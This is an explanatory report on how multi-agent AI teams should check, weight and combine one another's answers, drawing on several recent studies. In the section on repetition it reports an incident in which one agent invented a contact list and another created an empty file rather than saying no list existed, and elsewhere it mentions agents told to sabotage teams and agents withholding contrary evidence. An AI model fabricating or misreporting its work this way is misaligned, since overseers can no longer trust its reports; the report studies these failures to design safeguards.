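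For a company with known prices and a decent record of error rates, having ordinary software apply the checking rule therefore seems safer than leaving it to the orchestrator's model. Sol's results show that some models can apply it well, but only when they are given all the rules and costs. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, and no scenario involved more than three decisions. Estimating the numbers the rule needs is likely to be the hardest part in practice.

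### What agents do when checking costs them something

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how agents change their checking as they gain experience with a partner. In the study's survival game, four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each knows the answer to only one of four arithmetic puzzles. Agents A, B and C run on the model under test, while D follows a script Chen controls.

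In each round, an agent can pass, spend a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer the whole password. If the password is right, the surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents can see who has endorsed each answer but not the answer itself, so they have to infer D's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death.

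Checking costs a coin and a wrong answer can be fatal, so an agent that skips a check is relying on its partners to be right. Some models check more than others regardless of trust, so Chen compared each model with a copy that could reason normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If the model with memory checks less than the copy, Chen counts the difference as trust.

The middle columns of this table show checks per game. The last two show how much of the checking was aimed at D.

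| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Aimed at D, no memory | Aimed at D after one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 26% | 22% |

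The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right, while Flash hardly changed how much it checked. Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether GPT-5.4-mini's drop was statistically significant. These figures cover all checks, not just checks of D, so they measure trust in the team as a whole.

When D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro aimed much more of their later checking at D, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the team. Most models also checked more after this single early failure than they did with a perfect partner, although Sonnet's average was almost the same (2.19 checks against 2.20). When D failed twice after three good games, Opus's average rose from 1.33 to 2.51 and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. Trust returned gradually as D got later answers right, but for most models it hadn't fully recovered by the end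 of the eleven games.

The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, and Opus aimed 53%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet aimed 24% at D, and Opus 37%. Chen suggests that agents remember events as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story of an unreliable partner than two failures spread apart.

The effect is probably real, but these averages exaggerate it. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, a third of the games in the average came before the second failure. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the clustering affected whom the agents checked more than how often. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus's share was only 27%, though that average includes three games before the first failure.

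Giving clustered failures more weight can also be sensible, because an agent's reliability can change suddenly. A partner that is usually right will make occasional mistakes, but two in a row may mean that something has broken. If reliability never changed, the order of failures wouldn't matter.

Chen uses the results to argue against requiring agents to check one another as much as possible. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every version of the game and Flash had the lowest. In the versions where D sometimes failed, Flash checked 5.6 times a game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times and survived 84% of the time. In those games, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. Where delay is harmful, requiring constant checking could make a team less safe.

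The warning is fair, but the game makes it look stronger than it is. In Chen's game, an agent dies whenever the team hesitates, while few companies lose anything comparable if a fee calculation takes another hour. Chen also let each model choose how much to check, so Flash may have done badly for other reasons. AppWorld is better evidence because Wang and colleagues changed the checking policy while keeping the same agent. With constant checking, the agent completed many fewer tasks, but its harmful actions also fell by more than half.

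The study is small, too. Chen ran each model five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures. There was only one scripted partner, which couldn't explain a mistake or respond to being checked, and the puzzles were simple sums. The differences between models may well not carry over to other work or to newer models. The method is probably more useful than the ranking. A builder can let an agent check a partner's work at a penalty, vary that partner's record, and see whether the agent's checking changes to match.

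### A checking policy for the contracts team

For the contracts team, the policy needs to take account of what a mistake would cost, which kind of contract is involved, and how old the evidence about the agent is. Suppose a second agent can check a fee for $1.50. It catches 80% of mistakes in typed contracts and wrongly flags 3% of correct answers. The contracts desk charges $40, either to settle an alarm or to check an answer itself, and it catches 99.5% of mistakes. With these invented prices and rates, the longer version of the rule gives these limits for the cost of a mistake:

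| Case | Chance of error | Use the answer unchecked | Ask the second agent | Ask the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed contract, recent record | 4% | Below $120 | $120 to $4,400 | Above $4,400 |
| Typed contract, record three months old | 8% | Below $82 | $82 to $2,300 | Above $2,300 |
| Typed contract, new model with 20 tests | 22% | Below $54 | $54 to $710 | Above $710 |
| Scanned amendment | 63% | Below $64 | Never | Above $64 |

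The 4% and 63% are calculated from the search agent's record with the small-sample formula given earlier, and the 22% is the earlier estimate for its new model. For the three-month-old record, the table includes an assumed one in five chance that an unnoticed change has left the agent as unreliable as the new model.

The packaging contract has a scanned amendment and $20,000 at stake, so the desk should check the fee. By the rule, that check is worth about $12,400 and costs $40. If the fee is for a rough budget, where a mistake costs $5, then by the same rule it is better to use the figure unchecked, with a note that nobody has read the amendment. A company might still prefer to send every scan to the desk, because people tend to copy rough figures into more important documents.

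The orchestrator should apply the limits to each use of an answer, before any step that is hard to undo. AMV-Guard similarly steps in only when an agent is about to change something or take an action with outside consequences. If the employee later turns the rough budget into a formal notice, the orchestrator needs to decide again whether to check the same fee.

To guard against out-of-date entries, *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating stored information as a hypothesis until an agent has checked it against the current state of things. Checking every entry would take a lot of work, but some facts are easy to confirm. If the directory lists the search agent as unable to read scans, giving that agent one scanned page will show whether this is still true.

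Random checks keep the record current. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making these surprise audits more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. The chance is 1 − e^(−μt), where t is the time since the last audit and μ sets how quickly the chance rises. With μ = 0.1 per week, the chance is about 10% after one week and 63% after ten. The paper also proposes lowering an agent's rating exponentially with the time since its last test. An exponential curve falls fastest at the start, although the paper describes the decay as slow at first, so a builder who wants to rely on fresh results for a while should use a different curve.

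Factories have a tested way to respond when checks find mistakes. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard for inspecting batches of goods, tightens inspection when quality falls and allows less inspection when quality stays high. It applies separately to each producer and each production process. For agents, that means applying the rules separately to each configuration and task type, so a good run on typed contracts shouldn't reduce the checking of scans.

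SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when to switch between normal and tightened inspection. Inspection tightens if two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five in a row pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspection stops until the process is fixed. The rules deliberately give clustered failures extra weight, so two failures close together tighten inspection, but two failures fifty batches apart don't.

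The contracts team could apply the same rule to single answers. If two of the last five checked answers of one type are wrong, staff check every answer of that type until five in a row are right. An agent with a 4% error rate would make two or more mistakes in a given set of five less than 2% of the time, while an agent with a 22% error rate would do so about 30% of the time. The rule would therefore probably catch a serious decline within a few sets.

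Which agents need extra checks after a failure depends on what caused it. In Chen's game, D was a script and the other agents ran on a language model, so D's mistakes gave no reason to doubt the others, and it made sense to concentrate the checks on D. But if all three contract agents run on the same model, a new kind of misreading by the search agent is a good reason to check the other two as well.

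## How to combine answers when agents disagree

When agents disagree, the orchestrator can take the most common answer, weight some votes more than others, adopt the answer of the agent that knows most about the subject, or have the agents discuss the question and answer again. If all the agents have seen the same information, other methods rarely do better than a weighted vote. If each agent has facts that the others lack, any vote can produce the wrong answer, so the orchestrator first needs to have the agents share those facts.

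### Majority votes and weighted votes

Take a yes-or-no question. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that the agents' mistakes are independent, and that an agent is right with probability p whichever answer is true. Its vote for yes is then p / (1 − p) times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. For an agent that is right 90% of the time this ratio is 9, and for one that is right 60% of the time it is 1.5. Because the agents are independent, the orchestrator can multiply the ratios of all the agents that voted yes, do the same for no, and choose the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote gets the weight

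w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total wins. Under these assumptions, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies it to groups of language models.

The 90% agent has a weight of 2.20. A 60% agent has a weight of 0.41, so three have a combined weight of 1.22. If the three disagree with the 90% agent, the orchestrator should follow the 90% agent, which then has a 73% chance of being right. A majority vote would follow the three. Over many questions, the weighted vote would be right 90% of the time and the majority vote, with ties settled at random, about 76%. It would take six 60% agents to outvote the 90% agent.

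In this team, weighted voting amounts to deferring to the best agent, because its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. When agents are closer in accuracy, the others can outvote the best one. If one agent is right 80% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the two together have more weight than the first (1.69 against 1.39). Following them when they agree, and the first agent otherwise, gives 82.6% accuracy, slightly more than the best agent's 80%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the best weights beat any agent alone except in extreme cases, and that a plain majority vote is the best rule when all the agents are equally accurate.

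The weights have to come from somewhere, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that the rule is optimal only with the agents' true success rates. With raw success rates, an agent with three successes in three trials would have an infinite weight and outvote any number of colleagues. The small-sample formula from earlier gives it a more sensible 1.39. For the search agent, the same formula gives a weight of 3.14 on typed contracts and −0.51 on contracts with scanned amendments. A negative weight means that the agent's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. With only 14 results behind it, it's safer to set that weight to zero. (Σ-Mem's weighted voting uses its own scores instead of these logarithms.)

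The weights change when a question has more than two possible answers. If there are K possible answers and an agent's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, its weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With three possible answers, the three 60% agents have a combined weight of 3.30 and the 90% agent has 2.89, so the orchestrator should now follow the three. Agents that err independently rarely give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. But a termination fee has thousands of possible values, and agents that miss the same amendment will all answer $40,000. When one wrong answer is that likely, the two-answer formula is the better guide. Even that formula gives too much weight to agents that share their mistakes, which the next section addresses.

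### What discussion adds to a vote

Letting agents discuss their answers seems likely to help, since they can point out each other's errors. Researchers usually test this as a debate, in which each agent answers, then spends a few rounds reading the others' answers and reasoning and answering again, before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a simple vote on the first answers, using five copies of the same model on seven tests.

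| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's entire lead over the debate came from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. The two were level on the other six tests, even though the debate used several times as many model calls.

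Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent adds the answers it sees to its own tally of evidence. If every agent gives the right answer 60% of the time, on average 60% of what an agent reads is right. Its own chance of being right may rise or fall in a particular debate, but it stays at 60% on average. The model assumes that agents can't tell a good argument from a bad one, so debate helps only to the extent that they can tell the difference. When the experimenters used the answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%.

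*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents also switched from correct to incorrect answers during debate, and that a prompt rewarding correctness didn't appear to make these switches rarer.

A large gain in accuracy after discussion may have little to do with the other agents. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small models in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. On school mathematics, three rounds of discussion raised the accuracy of five-agent teams from 34% to 62%. However, the gain was 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 with 29. The prompts had asked for the answer before the reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think. On right-or-wrong questions, teams of different models did better than their average member, but not better than their strongest.

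When answers are numerical estimates, agents can average them instead of voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on questions that require a rough order of magnitude. Averaging up to 30 estimates from the same model cut the error by only about 6%, because the model tends to err in the same direction each time it answers a given question. A team of five different small models, however, outperformed its members. Averaging makes sense for a guess at next year's packaging costs, but not for a fee set by a contract. If one agent reports a fee of $40,000 and another reports $20,000, the average is $30,000, which is wrong if either agent is right.

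The tone of a discussion is a poor guide to whether agents have changed their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent chose the same option at the end as at the start. An orchestrator should therefore collect each agent's answer separately instead of inferring it from a friendly transcript.

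The best recent evidence for discussion comes from a different kind of work, optimisation problems. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten agents shared their findings on a forum. On eight of 12 tasks, a team scored higher than the best of ten agents that worked alone for the same time. On one of those eight, the team averaged 79.0 and the best solo agent 69.1. Because these tasks have scores, agents can check whether a method is better instead of trusting the agent that proposed it. On three tasks, adding a manager that assigned the work and had all reports pass through it made teams do worse than even independent agents. An orchestrator that divides the work well may still hurt results if it keeps agents from learning what the others have found.

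### Teams that know their expert

If the directory shows that one agent knows far more about a question than the others, the team should presumably follow that agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-organising teams do this. Four agents first gave their own opinions, then held four rounds of open discussion, speaking in random order. One agent, chosen at random, then reported the team's answer.

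The first set of tasks came from research on human groups. In two of them, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better. The experimenters created experts by giving one agent all the specialist information or by splitting it among all four agents. Only some teams knew who the experts were.

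Pappu and colleagues divide a team's shortfall relative to its expert working alone into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team still falls short once it knows.

| Task | Specialist information | Team doesn't know the experts | Team knows the experts | One agent with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
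| Moon | One agent | 25.1 | 25.4 | About 15 |
| Moon | Split | 30.1 | 29.4 | About 16 |
| Yacht | One agent | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20 to 21 |
| Yacht | Split | 30.9 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| President | One agent | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| President | Split | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

On the moon and yacht tasks, knowing who the expert was made almost no difference, even though the prompt told agents to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using expertise, not finding it. They contrast this with earlier studies in which human groups matched their expert once they knew who it was.

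The conclusion fits those two tasks well but is too strong for the rest. On the president task, naming the experts closed roughly half the gap, judging by the average errors. The results also may not hold for current models, because the ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two inexpensive models from 2024.

The second set of tasks used mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some teams. It had five benchmarks with 100 questions each, run twice. Here different models were right on different questions. The experimenters compared each team with an ideal choice of agent, which counts a question as correct if any of the team's four agents got it right.

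| Benchmark | Team doesn't know the expert | Team knows the expert | Ideal choice for each question | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 34% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 50% |
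| MMLU-Pro (university subjects) | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 53% |

Telling teams who the expert was closed between 34% and 55% of the gap. Failure to identify the expert accounted for slightly more than half of the gap on two of the five benchmarks, and for half on a third. Among teams that knew the expert, the largest loss was about 25%. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 37.6% for these teams, but that figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was.

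No real team member scored the ideal 61.5% on SimpleQA. Pappu and colleagues found that the best single model was typically 5% to 15% below the ideal choice, so some of the teams that knew which agent was the expert may have matched or beaten their best member. Still, these teams could have reached the ideal score by copying the labeled expert, because the label always identified an agent with the right answer if there was one. Their failure to do so is evidence that they didn't defer enough. But a company can't produce such labels without already knowing the answers. Its directory can show only which agent is usually best on questions of that type.

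To find out why the teams fell short, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify statements in about 30 discussions with a named expert for each ranking task. Two people checked 50 of the discussions and agreed with Gemini's labels 94% of the time. In a typical exchange on the moon task, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent proposed raising it to eighth place as a compromise.

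Teams fell further behind their expert the more often the other agents proposed compromises (a correlation of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the president task), and came closer to it the more often those agents deferred (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when the expert itself gave way. None of these correlations was statistically significant on the yacht task. A compromise ranking also almost inevitably differs from the expert's, so the correlations describe how the loss happened more than they explain it. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the cause is training models to be agreeable, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

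Larger teams fell further behind. On every ranking task, the correlation between team size (two, four or eight) and the shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59, whether or not the team knew which member was its expert.

Averaging did appear to protect teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly changed. They suggest that compromise dilutes bad advice as well as good. That's plausible, but they ran each version only three times, and no other agent had specialist information. They also didn't present the saboteur as the expert, which is the case a builder should worry about most.

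Other agents have deferred too readily. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a medical planning team in which one agent produced the correct plan and another chose a wrong one. When no agent had special status, two later agents followed the correct plan in all ten runs. When the prompt identified the mistaken agent as an authority, they followed that agent instead in all ten. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kasprova and colleagues in which explicit reliability rankings changed which agents had influence. How much agents defer therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so leaving it to a prompt is risky. If the record clearly favours one agent and the others have no extra information, the orchestrator can adopt that agent's answer and skip the discussion.

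### Facts that only one agent has

Deferring and voting can produce the right answer only if at least one agent has already given it. In a hidden profile, it may be that none has. Suppose a company is choosing between two packaging suppliers, North and South, and each advantage counts equally. Three agents all know that North is cheaper and delivers faster. The first agent also knows that South charges no termination fee, the second that South offers free storage, and the third that South gives a longer guarantee.

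Each agent sees the same two points for North and a different point for South, so all three vote for North. Together they know of two points for North and three for South. Since the vote is unanimous, weighting the votes can't change the result, and an orchestrator that checks for disagreement won't find any. The agents can discover the better choice only by exchanging what they know.

Human groups are often bad at combining what their members know, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser et al. (1995) tested whether it helps to tell group members who knows what. Groups of three read versions of a murder mystery, each missing some crucial clues, and then had to name the culprit. When the members learned who had extra information about each suspect, they mentioned more of the clues that only one person had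 and were more likely to solve the case. Privately telling each person which suspect they would know more about had no such effect. Stasser et al. conclude that members need to recognise one another's responsibilities, not just their own.

This result conflicts somewhat with the experiment Wagner describes, in which knowing who held which facts didn't by itself improve decisions. A directory probably helps mainly when it prompts people to ask for the missing facts. In an experiment described by Social Science Space, groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when most members knew beforehand who the expert was. That is a reason to show the relevant directory line to every agent in a discussion.

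*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two places, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel, are well prepared. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts means little alone, but together they rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

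Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 13% correct before discussion to 39% after, while people with all the facts got 60%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents improved from 1% to 23%, while those with all the facts got 73%.

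The most useful part of the study tries different remedies on GPT-4.1. On those three tasks, telling agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%. A separate test on 18 tasks used stronger measures:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| A separate agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
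| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Software adds all of each agent's facts to its first message | 93% | 98% |

So the agents could combine the facts well enough once they had them, and the failure was in sharing them. The score in the first row is probably too low to be a fair starting point, since GPT-4.1 scored 32% after ordinary discussion on a larger set of four-agent tasks. A rise from 32% to 80% or 93% would still be very large.

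In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of 400 trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other Claude models, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The Mythos 5 result shows that better models can largely overcome the problem, but a company that can give all the facts to one agent still has no reason to hold the discussion.

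### Deference and the lone dissenter

Solving a hidden profile can depend on one agent that is right when all the others disagree with it. A team that always follows its expert or its majority will ignore that agent, but one that takes every objection seriously will waste time and may follow a mistaken or dishonest agent. Anthropic, which also tested agents on sources that lie, points out that making agents more or less trusting in general fixes one of these problems by making the other worse.

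Appointing a permanent dissenter doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On three HiddenBench tasks, telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31% because the Gemini agents were already sharing information well.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied how a correct minority gets lost. After each round they asked every agent for its answer in private and compared that with what it had told the group. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c. If it does, it also comes to adopt the majority's answer privately with probability a. Agents that speak up may reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this corrects a wrong answer than spoils a right one. When nearly everyone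 is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority therefore grows only if c, the share of disagreements that agents hide, is below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide 30% of their disagreements, the minority grows by 27% a round, and if they hide 80%, it shrinks by 28%.

Tests on nine models, several of them from 2026, broadly matched the prediction. The further the rate of hidden disagreement rose above a team's own limit, the less the team gained from discussion, though the pattern was unclear on one of four benchmarks. Agents hid disagreement less and gained more from discussion when their instructions included the line "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", while an instruction to value cohesion had the opposite effects.

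But forcing agents to state their private answers didn't help most of the newer models. Of the four models tested, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved. The others already said in public what they answered in private. Mansuri and colleagues also found that models that reason before they answer tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. Turning reasoning off helped the teams, but it would make the same agents worse at most other work. It seems better not to let the agents choose what to share.

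This suggests that an orchestrator can reconcile deference with openness by treating facts and opinions differently. If a dissenter offers only a different opinion, the orchestrator should give that opinion as much weight as the dissenter's record supports, which may be very little. If the dissenter offers a new fact that somebody can check, for example by producing a letter from the supplier, its record hardly matters.

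A new fact can also change which part of the expert's record applies. The search agent should get a weight of 3.14 on a typed contract, so three colleagues who have each been right 70% of the time couldn't outvote it. But if any of them mentions a scanned amendment, the question becomes a type of task that the search agent has usually gotten wrong, and there is no longer a reason to defer to it.

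Without rules like these, influence may go to the wrong agents. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that discussion can beat both single agents and fixed voting schemes when the most competent agents have the most influence. They examine how an agent's influence depends on how confident it is, how confident it appears, and how much the others agreed with it from the start. Because agents are overconfident about their own work, their track records are a much better basis for influence than their confidence.

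### A procedure for the orchestrator

For a decision that matters, the orchestrator can work through these steps:

1. Ask each agent separately for its answer and for every fact it has that bears on any of the options, including facts against its own answer and documents it couldn't read. Each fact should come with its source.
2. Put the facts into one list and send it to all the agents, without the answers, so that nobody can simply join the majority.
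3. Ask each agent for one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and add any new facts to the list.
4. If one fact would settle the matter, have someone check it at the source.
5. Otherwise, have each agent answer again on its own, then add up the weights from the directory for this type of task.
6. If the totals are close or the stakes are high, send the question to a person.

The second and third steps draw on the exchange that worked on HiddenBench, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason to doubt the leading answer. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Hiding the answers in the second step is a precaution based on Mansuri and colleagues' results.

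The difference between the two totals also gives a rough chance of error for the last step. On a yes-or-no question with a difference of D, the chance that the winning side is wrong is 1 / (1 + e^D). When the 90% agent faces three 60% agents, D is 0.98 and the chance of error is 27%. By the basic checking rule, asking the contracts desk for $40 is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $150. The same agent's answer would seem far safer if no other agent had disagreed, so the orchestrator should keep a record of the disagreement after the vote.

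Suppose the contracts team gains a fourth agent that reads supplier emails. Three agents put the packaging fee at $40,000, and the fourth puts it at $20,000. A majority vote would give $40,000, and so would a vote weighted by the search agent's record on typed contracts. But the first step also collects the fourth agent's evidence, which is an email where the supplier mentions a 5% fee, and the search agent's note that it couldn't read one file because it was a scan. Someone at the contracts desk can then settle the fee by opening the scan, without a vote.

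An agent that has read 3,000 pages can't forward them all, and it may not realise which details matter to the other agents. The orchestrator can narrow the request by asking about each option in turn, or by asking what would have to be true for the other answer to be right. If an agent isn't allowed to share a confidential document, it should at least report that it has relevant information and who can authorise its release.

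Once the outcome is known, the orchestrator should score each agent on the answer it gave in the first step. Later answers depend on what the other agents contributed, so an agent that always joined the winning side would build up an excellent record without knowing anything itself. The orchestrator should also keep a separate record of which agent supplied the decisive fact, because the email agent may be wrong about most fees and still be the right one to ask.

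## How misplaced trust spreads errors, and how to limit it

The office cleaning contract gives its end date as 03/04/2027. The supplier writes the month first, so the contract ends on 4 March, but the search agent reads the date as 3 April and saves that in the team's shared notes. Unless the company gives 90 days' notice, the contract renews for another year at $60,000. The calculation agent counts back 90 days from the date in the notes and gets a deadline of 3 January 2027, a month after the real deadline of 4 December 2026. The drafting agent then puts both wrong dates into a memo to the office manager.

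In mid-December the manager asks whether the contract really ends on 3 April, and the orchestrator asks all three agents. The search agent finds its own note, the calculation agent adds 90 days to 3 January, and the drafting agent checks its memo. All three answer 3 April, so the orchestrator replies that three agents have confirmed the date. But only one agent has read the contract, and only once, and the deadline has already passed.

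Two of the three agents made no mistake of their own. They relied on the search agent because of its excellent record, but that record covers termination fees, and nobody had tested the agent on dates. Professional titles can also lead agents to trust a source on the wrong subject. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which agents that were accurate alone adopted a group's wrong answer, and did so more when the experimenters called the group "scientists" or "judges".

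### Errors passed along a chain

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, the whole chain is right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, this falls to 60%. If a check after every step corrects half of the mistakes, the five-step chain is right 88% of the time, and if it corrects four in five, 95%. These figures assume that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. If the same difficult contracts cause mistakes at every step, more than 77% of all answers are right even without checks, but answers about those contracts are right much less often than the average suggests.

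Later agents seem to catch few of the errors made by earlier ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Confidence can also grow along a chain without any new evidence. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

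The best-known figures on how team structure affects the growth of errors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In "independent" teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Reasoning turns per task | Error amplification |
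|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator directs the agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus debate | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification figure in the last column as the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents produce. The 17.2 for independent teams doesn't mean that those teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. By the paper's count of failed tasks, the teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as one agent. The amplification figure also didn't help to predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. Nor can 17.2 measure mistakes passing from one agent to another, because independent agents exchange no messages.

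The success rates are more useful. Joining agents' outputs without comparing them succeeded clearly less often than using one agent. The three structures in which an orchestrator or other agents examined the work succeeded about as often as one agent, but took roughly four to six times as many turns. The contracts team therefore has a reason to have somebody compare results, but also to ask whether one agent could do the whole job.

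### Repetition that looks like confirmation

The cleaning contract is invented, but Reid and colleagues describe a similar real case. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies have their own computers and lasting memories and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one of the four, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

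Nobody had planted the error, and the team was already a mix of models from different companies. This is a single incident with models that are now old, but it shows how an agent can make a claim look like a separate piece of evidence just by writing it down somewhere else.

An agent is also more likely to accept a claim it hears from several others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models each exposure as another chance to adopt an error. If an agent has a 30% chance of accepting a false date from any one colleague, it has a 1 − 0.7³ chance, or 66%, of accepting it after hearing it from three. To measure the spread, *From Spark to Fire* planted a marked error in the first agent's instructions. In systems where agents work in a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next.

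Adding a judge may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they settled the question by majority vote or left it to a judge that could see the original material.

Agents may follow a crowd even when nobody has made a mistake. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

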